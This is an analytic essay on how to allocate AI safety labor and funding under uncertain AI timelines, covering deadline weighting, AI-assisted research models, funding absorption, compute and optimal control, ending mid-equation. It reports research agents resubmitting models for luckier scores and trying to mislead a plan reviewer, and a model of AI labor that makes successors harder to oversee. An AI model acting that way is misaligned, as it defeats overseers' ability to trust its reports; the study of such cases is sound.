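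He argues against waiting for the uncertainty to clear up, because it probably won't until the events are under way, when only crude responses will be left. He recommends that governments and academics prepare more for an early arrival, but he also defends projects that take years to produce results, such as a book, which needs about five years to have an effect. He once thought there was no time left to write another one. He now estimates a one in five chance that it would come too late, so it keeps 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have.

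That calculation covers only the first effect in the formula. Ord thinks the extra multiplier for present neglect can matter more than the risk of finishing too late, but he doesn't estimate its size. Suppose extra work is worth three times as much if the deadline comes within five years. That case then accounts for 43 percent of the marginal value, and a book that would be finished too late for it keeps only 57 percent. The book would have to be 1.75 times as good as the best immediate project, instead of 1.25 times. Ord thinks a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. He guesses that a best option that takes five to ten years to produce results would remain the best about half the time.

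Multiplier applies similar weights to a two-year master's degree starting in January 2027. The degree is assumed to make someone 40 percent more effective until 2036 and to have no effect after that. If the person's work counts in proportion to Greenblatt's shares, studying gives 1.4 × 45 = 63 points and starting work at once gives 60. The post then multiplies the share before 2029 by three and the share after 2036 by a third. The four shares become 44, 24, 19 and 13 percent, so starting work at once gives 87 points and studying gives 61. The multipliers are loosely based on a 2024 survey on a slightly different question and, according to the post, may be totally wrong.

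There is also an argument for giving early deadlines less weight. Forethought points out in its note on leverage that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. In its two sets of estimates, that future is 29 and 54 percent more valuable if full automation of AI research comes in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a fast, early transition is more likely to leave a few people with extreme power. The value for 2045 is lower than for 2035, because authoritarian governments may have more influence by then. A planner can account for these differences by multiplying each term of the formula by the value of success at that date. In the first example, making late success 50 percent more valuable lowers the early share only from 90 to 85 percent. The estimates are also fragile, since Forethought says that repeating the exercise on another day could easily have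 put 2027 ahead.

The note's advice depends on what a person can contribute. Researchers and policy experts who can start immediately should probably focus on short timelines, and their work would also build a community that could turn to other problems if the deadline came later. Funders should plan more for a 2035 deadline, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two.

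People also disagree about whether the field already gives early deadlines enough weight. Ord suspects that people working on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging to betting on an early arrival, though he says it is hard to know everything they are working on. The post on Multiplier suggests that the field's present mix may not be far from the post's weighted shares, which put 44 percent before 2029.

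## Counting the future labor of AI systems

The value of one more researcher-year depends on *R*(*T*), the total relevant research the community will have done by each possible deadline *T*. Until recently, people did nearly all such research. If AI systems can do safety research before the deadline, they may do most of it, perhaps in the last year or two. The value of human work today then depends on the amount of AI labor (research by AI systems, measured in the human researcher-years the same work would take) and on whether that labor replaces human work or relies on it.

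### Labor that adds up and labor that multiplies

*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* contrasts two simple models. In the additive model, solving the problem takes a fixed amount of research, and it doesn't matter whether people or AI systems do it. In the multiplicative model, human experts gradually become managers of AI researchers, and progress depends on how well they direct the work and judge the results. What people learn today would then yield ten times as much research output later.

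The post has no equations, but logarithmic returns make the difference easy to derive. Let *H* be human work and *A* be AI labor, both added up over the years to the deadline. In the additive model the total is *H* + *A*, so one more unit of human work is worth

1 / (*H* + *A*),

leaving out the same constant as before. With 10,000 researcher-years of human work and no AI labor, this is 1/10,000. With 90,000 researcher-years of AI labor it is 1/100,000, a tenth as much.

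In the multiplicative model the total is proportional to *H*^*a* × *A*^*b*, where *a* and *b* describe how strongly progress depends on each kind of labor. The logarithm of the total is *a* ln *H* + *b* ln *A* plus a constant, so one more unit of human work is worth

*a* / *H*.

Since *A* doesn't appear in this expression, the 90,000 researcher-years of AI labor don't change the value of human work. AI labor does make each unit of human work lead to more research, as the post claims. But it also increases the total by the same factor, and with logarithmic returns a given amount of research is worth less when the total is larger, so the two effects cancel. The multiplicative model is therefore a reason to keep doing research now, but not a reason to think that AI will make it ten times as valuable.

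Real research probably lies somewhere between these models or beyond them. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, is a number for how easily one kind of labor can replace another. It is infinite in the additive model, 1 in the multiplicative model, and below 1 if the two kinds of labor need each other even more. If both kinds have equal weight, one more unit of human work is worth *s*/*H*, where

*s* = 1 / (1 + (*A*/*H*)^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*)).

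The table shows *s* for 10,000 researcher-years of human work and three illustrative amounts of AI labor.

| Elasticity *σ* | *A* = 10,000 | *A* = 90,000 | *A* = 990,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (additive) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 1 (multiplicative) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, more AI labor makes human work more valuable, but only because there is too little human work to make use of most of the AI labor. The total cannot exceed twice the human work, or 20,000 researcher-years here. It is 18,000 when AI labor reaches 90,000, and multiplying that AI labor by eleven raises the total by only 10 percent.

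The effect of AI labor on the value of human work also depends on the returns curve. With the S-shaped curve that gives an even chance of success at 50,000 researcher-years, the 90,000 researcher-years of AI labor raise the value of human work by about 25 percent, even in the additive model, because without the AI labor the field would stay on the flat early part of the curve.

### How long the help lasts

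The amount of AI labor depends on how long people have useful AI researchers before the deadline. Suppose 1,000 people work on safety and AI makes the field ten times as fast. AI then adds 9,000 researcher-years each year, so it would take ten years to supply the 90,000 in the illustration.

Few people expect the period to last that long. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a post by a member of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, suggests that a span of three months to three years may largely determine how well AI turns out. At a tenfold speedup, AI would supply between 2,250 and 27,000 researcher-years in that time. In the additive model with 10,000 researcher-years of human work, this lowers the value of human work by 18 to 73 percent.

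Delays reduce the contribution further, because people need time to fit new systems into their projects and make them safe to use. One optimistic estimate, for the case in which AI overtakes top human experts within four years, includes one year of research at three times the present speed and one at ten times. Those two years would add eleven years of work, but the estimate assumes that delays and safety measures remove half of the gain, leaving about six. For a field of 1,000 people, that is 6,000 researcher-years. In the additive model, the value of human work then falls by a little over a third, compared with a tenfold cut in the first illustration.

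A 2026 model by the research group EleutherAI gives a similar amount. It compares the AI labor used to build AI with the labor of a fixed human workforce, and defines the two as equal when removing the AI labor would halve progress. If AI labor grows exponentially, it takes about 1.4 years to grow from equaling the human labor to ten times as much. In that time, AI would do about five and a half years' worth of the human workforce's work. Another 1.4 years of the same growth would add 55 years' worth.

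Almost all the AI labor therefore comes at the end. If safety research followed the same path but started six months late, it would get less than half as much AI labor by any given deadline, so preparations that let researchers use a new system in its first week could be very valuable.

A planner should also allow for getting no useful AI labor. The deadline may come before AI can do safety research, or people may be unable to trust the results. Suppose the chance of this is 30 percent, and otherwise AI supplies 90,000 researcher-years. In the additive model, human work then keeps 37 percent of the value it would have without AI, compared with 10 percent if the AI labor were certain. About four fifths of that remaining value comes from the case in which AI doesn't help. Someone who believes in the additive model should therefore choose work that would matter in that case.

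### When capabilities research speeds up too

The same systems will speed up the research that brings the deadline closer. Suppose that dangerous AI is five years away at the present speed of capabilities research, the work that makes AI systems more capable. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, the deadline arrives in six months, and the safety field still does five years' worth of work. If it makes safety research only three times as fast, the field does a year and a half's worth. In general,

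safety work before the deadline = years left at present speed × *m*/*c*,

where *m* is the speedup of safety research and *c* is the speedup of capabilities research.

In the slower case, AI labor reduces the total for a field of 1,000 people from 5,000 researcher-years to 1,500. If the field had already done 10,000 researcher-years, an additional one would be worth 30 percent more than in a world without AI researchers, even in the additive model. Computing power also limits the pace of capabilities research, especially in training large models. The formula assumes that only labor does, so it may overestimate how much AI researchers speed up that research.

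AI may speed up capabilities research more than safety research. An AI system can improve a training method by trying many versions and keeping whichever scores best, but much of safety research has no score that people trust. One rough exercise rated five areas of each kind of research from 1 to 10 on how easily AI could speed them up. Capabilities research averaged 6.5 and safety research 5.2, with alignment theory lowest at 4.0. The ratings are guesses, and the result depends on how they are weighted. One capabilities area, training large models from scratch, scored below three of the five safety areas, mainly because it needs so much computing power.

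The gap between the two speedups may be widest in the middle of the transition, when AI may already do some kinds of research extremely well and others badly. Early on, AI helps every field a little, so no field can get far ahead. Later, very capable systems should be able to do every kind of research, so the balance would depend mainly on where people direct them.

Slowing capabilities research in that middle period would allow more safety work than slowing it now. A six-month pause today gives a field of 1,000 people 500 researcher-years. If AI made them ten times as fast, the same pause would give the equivalent of 5,000. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* notes that people who want a pause to solve alignment but don't expect it to be very long seem to assume that research will be faster in the future.

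AI labor may also work against its users. EleutherAI divides the AI labor that builds new systems into cooperative labor, which helps people oversee the next generation, and uncooperative labor, which makes later systems harder to oversee. Cooperative systems sometimes produce uncooperative successors by accident, and people try to detect and correct these successors. With the central settings, uncooperative labor levels off at about 25 percent of the total. If the same share of safety research were uncooperative and simply useless, 90,000 researcher-years would shrink to 67,500. If each uncooperative researcher-year undid three others, AI labor would add nothing on net.

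The 25 percent figure is very uncertain. EleutherAI treats all misbehavior as if it spread to later systems, which isn't true today, and plausible settings of its model lead to outcomes ranging from safety to AI takeover. Halving the rate of accidents, or making detection and correction three to six times as effective, would bring the share just below 10 percent. People in the model also have to keep control throughout the period in which AI labor grows, because there is no single moment at which they hand research over to AI.

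### Evidence from automated research

Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested how much research AI systems could do with little or no human direction. Both used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but they got very different results.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten known faults of language models, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with harmful requests. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small open model with it, and saw the model's scores on three to five tests. It then posted its findings for the other agents and tried again. The researchers rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge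 or following instructions.

For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea for each fault.

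This comparison favors the agents because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. A second comparison is more relevant to the choice between models. In 30 runs the agents began with a researcher's idea, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well, so Chen and colleagues detected no benefit from an experienced researcher's direction on these tasks. This result fits the additive model.

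Earlier human work mattered more. An AI system can replace a supervisor and still depend on findings and tests that people produced years before. When the researchers removed the survey of past research from the runs on flattery, the agents closed 21 percent of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29 percent, though with a single run of each kind this is only suggestive. But 98 percent of the agents' methods for reducing flattery used a technique that built on a 2023 paper by humans. People had also chosen and checked the tests, and agents that optimized for only one test didn't find methods that worked more generally.

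The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor, also based on Claude Opus 4.8, flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent. In 26 cases an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, and in 8 it had tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. But Chen and colleagues point out that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the figure is weak evidence of how much of the labor of more capable systems people could trust.

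They also asked a somewhat weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on simulated conversations covering the ten faults to 65 percent. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72 percent. This is some evidence that each generation of AI can help make the next one safer, though only for faults that people already know how to measure.

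In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) chose research questions that had no score to improve. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting when a model's data have changed. An agent had six days, \$3,000 of AI use and separate computing credits to write a paper on each. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

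The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing setups and wrote complete papers. But the graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own, and dropped them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again.

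More AI labor would probably not have fixed these papers, since both agents finished with over half of their \$3,000 unspent. The agents lacked the judgment to see that a result wasn't good enough and to choose a better approach. The multiplicative model assumes that people provide that judgment. But nobody directed the agents during the research, so the study can't show how much a good supervisor would have helped.

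The study also covers only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of its designers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Repeating one question with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced most of the same failures, although that agent spent its whole \$3,000 in just over two days. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which could soon produce different results.

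Neither study measures the elasticity of substitution for safety research as a whole. Chen and colleagues varied human direction, but only on tasks with a clear score, and Kirgis and colleagues studied open-ended questions without varying human direction. To estimate the elasticity, researchers would have to vary both the experts' time and the amount of AI labor on the same open-ended questions. For now, a planner could reasonably treat human and AI labor as nearly additive where people trust the measurements, and as complements (each making the other more useful) where they don't.

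### Which human work to do now

To add this division to the model, suppose that safety depends equally on measurable and open-ended research, and that people plan to do 5,000 researcher-years of each. Let the total be proportional to the square root of the product of the two. If AI adds 90,000 researcher-years of measurable research only, one more human researcher-year is worth 0.5/95,000 in measurable research and 0.5/5,000 in open-ended research, or 19 times as much. If people move all their planned work to open-ended research, their last researcher-year is worth half of what it would be without AI, compared with a tenth in the simple additive model.

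Work on oversight makes more of the AI labor usable. In a reply to *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, one reader argued that someone who wants AI to solve a particular problem should improve the methods for monitoring and checking AI systems, so that people can use more capable systems at the same risk, rather than study the problem to become a better supervisor. The reader thought that a shortage of skilled supervisors wouldn't hold up research for long, and that better oversight would help people working on other problems too.

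Whether oversight work is better than direct research depends partly on how human and AI labor combine. Suppose people can safely use only half of the 90,000 researcher-years of available AI labor. Raising that share by one percentage point makes another 900 usable. In the additive model, this is better than direct research if it takes fewer than 900 researcher-years of human work. In the multiplicative model with equal exponents, the extra point increases usable AI labor by 2 percent, which has the same effect as 2 percent more human work, or 200 researcher-years. Oversight is then better only if the extra point takes fewer than 200 researcher-years, so it has to be more than four times as productive as the additive model requires.

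The post's author objected that nobody can measure the chance of catastrophe, so saying that a more capable system carries the same risk means little until basic research makes such estimates possible. The reader suggested asking instead whether a company's safety team is equally worried about both systems. People can act on the answer, but the team could be equally wrong about both systems.

Long projects may keep more of their value under a short deadline than one would expect. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, the forum user Vladimir_Nesov (2025) argued that AI systems could continue research that people have no time to finish. The systems could use even a very incomplete theory to decide what to work on, and without it people would have to rely more on the systems' own judgment. He thought this applied especially to theoretical work such as decision theory.

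Suppose 50 researcher-years of theory have a 10 percent chance of redirecting 1 percent of the 90,000 researcher-years of AI labor from useless work to useful work. The expected gain is 90 researcher-years, so in the additive model the theory is a better use of the 50 researcher-years than direct research. If the chance is only 1 percent, the expected gain is 9. Charbel-Raphaël, a reader, replied that short timelines probably make long-term research about ten times less useful, which would reverse the choice. He also warned that a mistaken theory could lead later AI systems in the wrong direction.

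AI systems will also contribute to the research only if someone assigns them to it. Nikola Jurkovic, another reader of Vladimir_Nesov's post, wrote that if a company's leaders don't respect a line of research, their AI systems are unlikely to pursue it. Researchers who hope to hand their work to AI should therefore put more effort into making a convincing case for it. Others replied that outside researchers could use publicly available systems, as long as at least one leading company keeps selling access. But companies might reserve most of their computing power for their own research.

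Engineering is the clearest case for waiting. If a project would take six months now but two months with next year's agents, a researcher can write the plan and work on something else first, losing nothing unless someone needs the result sooner. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* recommends writing detailed proposals for such projects now, especially those that many agents could work on at once. It also recommends preparing measures of success that are hard to cheat, because people will have little time to examine thousands of AI proposals. It predicts that capable AI will make most of this preparation obsolete, but even a few months' head start could let one generation of AI help make the next one safer.

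Some work will stay slow however much AI labor there is. Improving the physical security of computing sites can take months or years, and so can changing how a company's staff behave or persuading its leaders to give safety research enough computing power. A reader of Vladimir_Nesov's post gave the example of research on aging, much of which consists of collecting data about very slow processes. Even if AI can analyze twenty years of measurements in a day, somebody must have started taking them twenty years earlier.

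## Turning money into research labor

The models so far count labor in researcher-years, but funders have dollars, which they can't convert into labor at a fixed price or as quickly as they like. Funding has recently grown much faster than the workforce. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization, the largest funder of AI safety, committed \$168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and \$351 million in 2025. It was on track for more than \$1 billion in 2026, about six times the 2024 figure. If the workforce grew at the rates in the staff counts, it would have grown by a factor of 1.5 to 2 in those two years.

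Absorptive capacity is the rate at which a field can put new money or people to good use. It depends on how far pay must rise to attract more researchers, how quickly organizations can hire and train them, and how many good projects funders can find and check.

### Raising pay

Suppose 100 researchers earn \$200,000 each and the labor supply elasticity is 2, meaning that a 1 percent raise attracts 2 percent more researchers. To hire one more person, employers have to raise pay by half a percent, or \$1,000. The new researcher costs about \$200,000, and giving the other 100 the same raise costs another \$100,000, so one more researcher costs \$300,000. With a salary of *w* and an elasticity of *ε*, the general formula is

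cost of one more researcher = *w* × (1 + 1/*ε*).

At an elasticity of 1 the cost would be \$400,000, and at 5 it would be \$240,000. All these figures are illustrative.

Under the same assumption, when the budget changes by a large amount, the workforce is proportional to the budget raised to the power *ε*/(1 + *ε*), which is two thirds if the elasticity is 2. Ten times the money then pays for 4.6 times as many people, each earning about \$430,000.

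The elasticity is higher for one organization than for the whole field. An organization can hire from others in the field by offering modestly higher pay, but the field only grows if people join from outside. A planner who estimates the elasticity from one employer's hiring will therefore underestimate the cost of expanding the field. However, the extra \$100,000 may not be wasted if better pay keeps some researchers from leaving.

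Published pay varies widely. Anthropic offers fellows in its safety research program a fixed-term stipend of \$3,850 a week, equivalent to about \$200,000 a year. MATS offers a stipend of \$19,200 for its winter 2027 program, plus free housing and food. Among nonprofits, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from the funding platform Manifund, lists research fellowships at Schmidt Sciences for \$160,000 and engineering jobs at the Survival and Flourishing Corp for \$250,000 to \$350,000. Coefficient Giving is encouraging some of its grantees to budget for higher salaries to compete for the best people. If these grantees mostly compete with each other, the higher salaries will raise costs without adding researchers.

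### Hiring and mentoring

Higher pay can attract applicants within weeks, but an organization needs much longer to make good use of them. Suppose a field can absorb 30 percent more people a year, which is within the range of recent growth. If its budget suddenly grows tenfold, its workforce will take almost nine years (ln 10/ln 1.3) to grow tenfold, even if salaries stay the same.

The table shows how much extra labor the larger budget buys before a deadline, assuming a field of 1,000 people that would otherwise stay the same size.

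| Years before the deadline | Extra researcher-years if hiring were instant | Extra researcher-years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | 140 |
| 3 | 27,000 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 45,000 | 5,300 |
| 10 | 90,000 | 36,500 |

With five years left, waiting two years before starting to expand cuts the extra labor from 5,300 researcher-years to 1,600. The saved money would earn two years' interest, but the field couldn't use it to hire any faster. This supports Coefficient Giving's claim that money is worth more to organizations today than in two years, because they need time to hire and plan.

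A large grant can appear in funding figures long before anyone does the work. In 2026, Coefficient Giving approved \$160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization. At \$300,000 per researcher-year, that would pay for about 530 researcher-years, but Resolution first has to find researchers.

Training programs show where some of the delay comes from. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* follows the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026. An automated screen passed 1,991 of them, and a second round of scoring by language models cut the number to 804. Mentors ranked 189, of whom 126 received offers (5.7 percent of all applicants) and 63 went on a waiting list. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* reports that 108 people eventually accepted.

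MATS accepted only 5.7 percent of applicants, but more of them could probably have done useful research. It made the second cut partly to leave a number that mentors could review, so some capable people probably never reached a mentor. Even so, more money might not have quickly filled a much larger program. Offering places to everyone on the waiting list would have increased the number of offers by only half, and further growth would have required mentors to consider or accept more people.

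The number of mentors has grown faster than the number of fellows. MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors, selected from 115 mentor applicants. *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors. At the 2025 ratio, 100 mentors would have taken about 170 fellows. But some projects have several mentors, so the count may overstate how much mentoring is available. Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with a mentor, which isn't much time per fellow, but someone also has to employ and manage them after the program.

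*There should be more AI safety orgs* argued in 2023 that a lot of talent was going unused because existing organizations didn't grow fast enough to absorb it, and that the field needed more organizations. New organizations also need founders, and *AI safety undervalues founders* complains that the field gives them much less attention than it gives researchers.

### Choosing what to fund

Money can also sit unspent because nobody has decided where it should go. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants at Coefficient Giving, writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than \$30 million in the first year. If Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, he says, that money will usually stay in an account for another year.

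In a simple model, the amount a field can give away in a year is the number of grantmakers times the amount each can direct. A commenter on the post estimated that there are about 50 full-time AI safety grantmakers. At \$30 million each, they could direct \$1.5 billion a year. The expected 2026 totals in Manifund's digest add up to about \$1.85 billion, compared with roughly \$570 million in 2025, although some money is counted twice because funders give to each other. lukeprog expects philanthropists to try to spend tens of billions within several years. Giving away \$10 billion a year would take more than 330 grantmakers at \$30 million each.

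That rate varies enormously, though. The table gives Manifund's figures, many of them estimates, for five funders. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, Longview Philanthropy advises major donors, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes grants for a few wealthy donors, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) looks for urgent gaps.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | AI safety staff | 2026 dollars per staff member |
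|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | \$409M | \$1B | 75 | \$13M |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | \$250M | 3 | \$83M |
| Longview Philanthropy | \$60M | \$200M | 18 | \$11M |
| SFF | \$35M | \$64M | 10 | \$6M |
| AISTOF | \$15M | \$40M | 1 | \$40M |

The staff numbers include some people who don't choose grants, and they leave out SFF's twelve part-time recommenders. Even so, funders clearly have some choice about how much checking to do. In a comment on lukeprog's post, the writer Scott Alexander named five organizations he thought could each make good use of another \$10 million. He pointed out that SFF moves millions of dollars after a month or two of work by temporary staff, so he couldn't see why Coefficient Giving needed so many more grantmakers to do the same.

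Muehlhauser replied that an organization can have room for more money and still fall below Coefficient Giving's standard or be waiting in the queue. Some organizations also want money from other funders so that they don't depend on one. Much of the planned work is slower than judging applications because it involves identifying a gap, designing a project to fill it and persuading someone to lead it. He had already written in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025) that funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they would like to support.

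Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, estimated that there were about 1,400 people in the field, or 28 for each grantmaker, and thought one grantmaker could handle more than that. A member of Coefficient Giving's staff answered that the relevant number was how many people could be working on AI safety if someone funded them. Abramovitch wasn't convinced, and wrote that if money is plentiful and good projects are scarce, perhaps some grantmakers should leave to do the work themselves.

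Both sides are probably right about different parts of the field. Large funders lack people to find and run ambitious projects, while some small projects still lack money. In a 2026 round run by grantmaking.ai, reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications, but the \$1 million available paid for only 33. Funding the other 58 at the average grant of about \$30,000 would have cost less than \$2 million. *We're building grantmaking.ai public funding infrastructure* attributes part of the problem to duplicated checking, because each funder has to gather the same information about an applicant.

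Grant selection can speed up faster than hiring. Coefficient Giving shortened its investigations and now usually needs only one person besides the main investigator to approve a grant. It approved \$10 million for a new institute for mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation. But the organization still calls staff time the main limit on its impact, and says there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

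### One exponent for several limits

Cook and Corlouer represent all of this with a single exponent, *η*. The research added in a year is proportional to that year's spending raised to the power *η*. Their best guess for *η* is 0.3, with a 90 percent range from 0.1 to 0.6. At 0.3, doubling a year's spending multiplies the research added that year by 2^0.3, or about 1.23, and ten times the spending roughly doubles it.

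Rising wages alone would give an exponent higher than 0.3, since a labor supply elasticity of 2 corresponds to an exponent of two thirds. But each researcher may also contribute less when more people work in parallel. If research progress rises only with the square root of the workforce, the combined exponent is 2/3 × 1/2, or one third. So 0.3 is a reasonable figure for a field that has had time to adjust, but it already includes the loss from parallel work, and subtracting that loss again would count it twice.

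The exponent is less suitable for a sudden change in spending, because it ignores how long the field has had to prepare. With an exponent of 0.3, a tenfold increase in spending doubles the rate of research immediately and has no further effect. With the 30 percent hiring limit and the wage elasticity of 2, the workforce would be 1.3 times as large after one year, 2.2 times after three and 4.6 times after about six. The exponent therefore overstates the increase in research in the first two years. Later it may understate the increase, unless parallel work wastes much of the additional labor.

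How a funder can address a shortage of research labor depends on the cause. If pay is the limit, the funder can only decide whether another researcher is worth \$300,000. If mentoring is the limit, experienced researchers have to start teaching years before the labor is needed. If selection is the limit, hiring one more grantmaker can put another \$30 million to use within a year. Cook and Corlouer's exponent is the same in all three cases, so their model can't show that one of these purchases would make later spending more productive.

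The main shortage can also change quickly. *Alignment grantmaking is funding-limited right now* reported in 2023 that funders had gone, within a month or two, from having too few good projects to having too little money, although the evidence was mostly word of mouth. More recently, *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, a post by Coefficient Giving, called efforts to reduce AI risks "profoundly underfunded". By September 2026, the organization was describing staff time as its main limit.

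Cook and Corlouer acknowledged that the constant exponent was a limitation. They noted that funders seemed to lack vetting capacity and good projects that could expand, and that early grants might improve later returns. They considered letting returns depend on past spending, so that gradual growth would be more productive than sudden growth, but this would have made the model more complicated and perhaps harder to solve.

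### Money saved for the last year

Their model uses a separate exponent for the fire alarm period, the final stretch when the deadline is known and savings can be spent quickly. They guess that this exponent is 0.05 for research, so doubling spending produces only 3.5 percent more research, and spending ten times as much produces 12 percent more. Doubling research in this period would take about a million times as much money.

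The hiring limit leads to a similar conclusion. If the period lasts six months, a field that grows at 30 percent a year can do about 7 percent more work than it would have done anyway, whether its budget doubles or grows a hundredfold. The gain is smaller if new people take time to become productive.

A funder might do somewhat better by hiring people who already have the right skills or by persuading researchers not to leave. People might also be more willing to help as the deadline approached, and they would have a clearer idea of the system they were dealing with. Cook and Corlouer weighed these advantages against the likely panic, poor coordination and secrecy. They also suspected that people would be less motivated by money if they believed AGI was near.

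So money saved for the last year buys little human research. A funder who wants to save needs something else worth buying that year, most obviously computing power to run AI researchers.

### Buying compute

Compute is already a large part of the cost of research. Anthropic gives its fellows about \$15,000 of compute a month, nearly as much as their stipends. A winter place at MATS comes with \$24,000 of compute, which is more than the stipend. In October 2026, NVIDIA committed compute valued at \$250 million over five years to research in the UK on the safety and security of AI agents. That averages \$50 million a year, which would supply compute for about 280 fellows at Anthropic's rate.

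A team can use more compute without hiring anyone, and if the funder has already checked the team, a larger compute grant needs little further investigation. The amount of AI labor it buys still depends on how many systems people can direct. A simple version is

AI labor = the smaller of *B*/*c* and *kL*,

where *B* is the compute budget, *c* is the price of AI labor equivalent to one researcher-year, *L* is the number of people directing the work, and *k* is the number of researcher-years of AI labor each of them can direct in a year.

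Suppose 1,000 people can each direct 10 researcher-years of AI labor a year, and each researcher-year costs \$50,000. The field can then spend at most \$500 million a year on AI labor. A funder who has saved \$2 billion to spend in the final year can't use three quarters of it. Training 100 more people beforehand would have let the field use another 1,000 researcher-years of AI labor that year, so early hiring can make later compute more valuable. This limit would matter much less if AI systems could direct each other reliably.

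Funding doesn't guarantee access to the most capable AI systems. Anthropic's fellows mostly use open models and publicly available services, so their compute budgets don't buy access to unreleased systems. Near the deadline, the most capable systems may be available only inside the companies that built them. Cook and Corlouer thought that perhaps only a few highly skilled researchers would then have the information and tools to do useful work. A larger budget can't solve this unless a company agrees to sell access.

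Compute prices could rise or fall. If the price of AI labor halved every year and savings earned 7 percent, \$1 million saved for three years would buy almost ten times as much AI labor as it would today. But AI companies will want the same chips for their own research, and that demand could raise prices just when safety researchers need the most compute. A funder could reserve capacity in advance, but would risk paying for it in the wrong year.

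To see whether saving is worthwhile, let *m* be the cost of one more human researcher-year now, *n* its relevance weight, *r* the interest rate and *T* the number of years to the deadline. If human and AI labor are interchangeable, a saved dollar buys more relevant research when

(1 + *r*)^*T* / *c* > *n* / *m*.

Suppose *m* is \$300,000, *n* is 0.5, the interest rate is 7 percent and the deadline is five years away. Saving is better as long as AI labor equivalent to one researcher-year costs less than about \$840,000 at the deadline. If there is a 30 percent chance that AI labor will be useless or unavailable, the threshold falls to about \$590,000.

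Both figures are too high, because whenever the saved money can buy AI labor, everyone else will have access to it too. In the earlier illustration with 90,000 researcher-years of AI labor, extra research is worth only a tenth as much when AI labor is available, while human research done now also helps if it never becomes available. Saving is then better only if AI labor costs less than about \$160,000.

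Nobody has a reliable price to compare with this. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had budgets equivalent to about \$180,000 a year, and the fastest spender spent at a rate of roughly \$500,000 a year. These figures cover only running costs, but the price of a researcher-year also depends on how much usable research the agents produce, and the graders rejected the agents' papers.

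## Solving for the best schedule

How much of this year's labor should go into research depends on what the community will do in every later year, so a planner has to choose for all the years together. The earlier comparisons covered only a few plans, such as recruiting for four years and then switching to research, so they could have missed the best one. Optimal control is the mathematics of choosing a whole schedule to maximize one final quantity.

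### A problem with two stocks

The smallest useful version has two stocks, the number of researchers *L* and cumulative research *R*. The planner controls *s*, the share of labor that goes into capacity building. If nobody leaves and research never loses relevance, then

d*L*/d*t* = *gsL* and d*R*/d*t* = (1 − *s*)*L*,

where *g* is again the yield from recruiting.

The aim is the highest chance of success at a deadline that nobody knows. Let *p*(*T*) be the chance per year, as seen from today, that the deadline falls at date *T*, and let *P*(*R*) be the returns curve. The expected chance of success is then

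∫ *p*(*T*) × *P*(*R*(*T*)) d*T*,

taken over all future dates. Weighting each date by its probability, as before, leaves an ordinary integral with nothing random in it. With a constant hazard rate *h*, *p*(*T*) is *h* × exp(−*hT*).

### Shadow prices

Recruiting adds nothing to this integral directly. To compare it with research, optimal control gives each stock a shadow price, which is the amount that one more unit at a given date would add to the final objective. Let *a* be the price of one more researcher and *b* the price of one more researcher-year of finished research. The Hamiltonian combines everything the community gains at a given moment:

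*H* = *p*(*t*)*P*(*R*) + *a* × *gsL* + *b* × (1 − *s*)*L*.

The first term is the chance of success if the deadline comes now, multiplied by the chance that it does. The second is the value of the new recruits, and the third that of the new research. According to Pontryagin's maximum principle, the central theorem of optimal control, the best schedule maximizes *H* at every date, given the right marginal values for recruits and research.

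The prices follow two equations:

−d*b*/d*t* = *p*(*t*) × *P*′(*R*)

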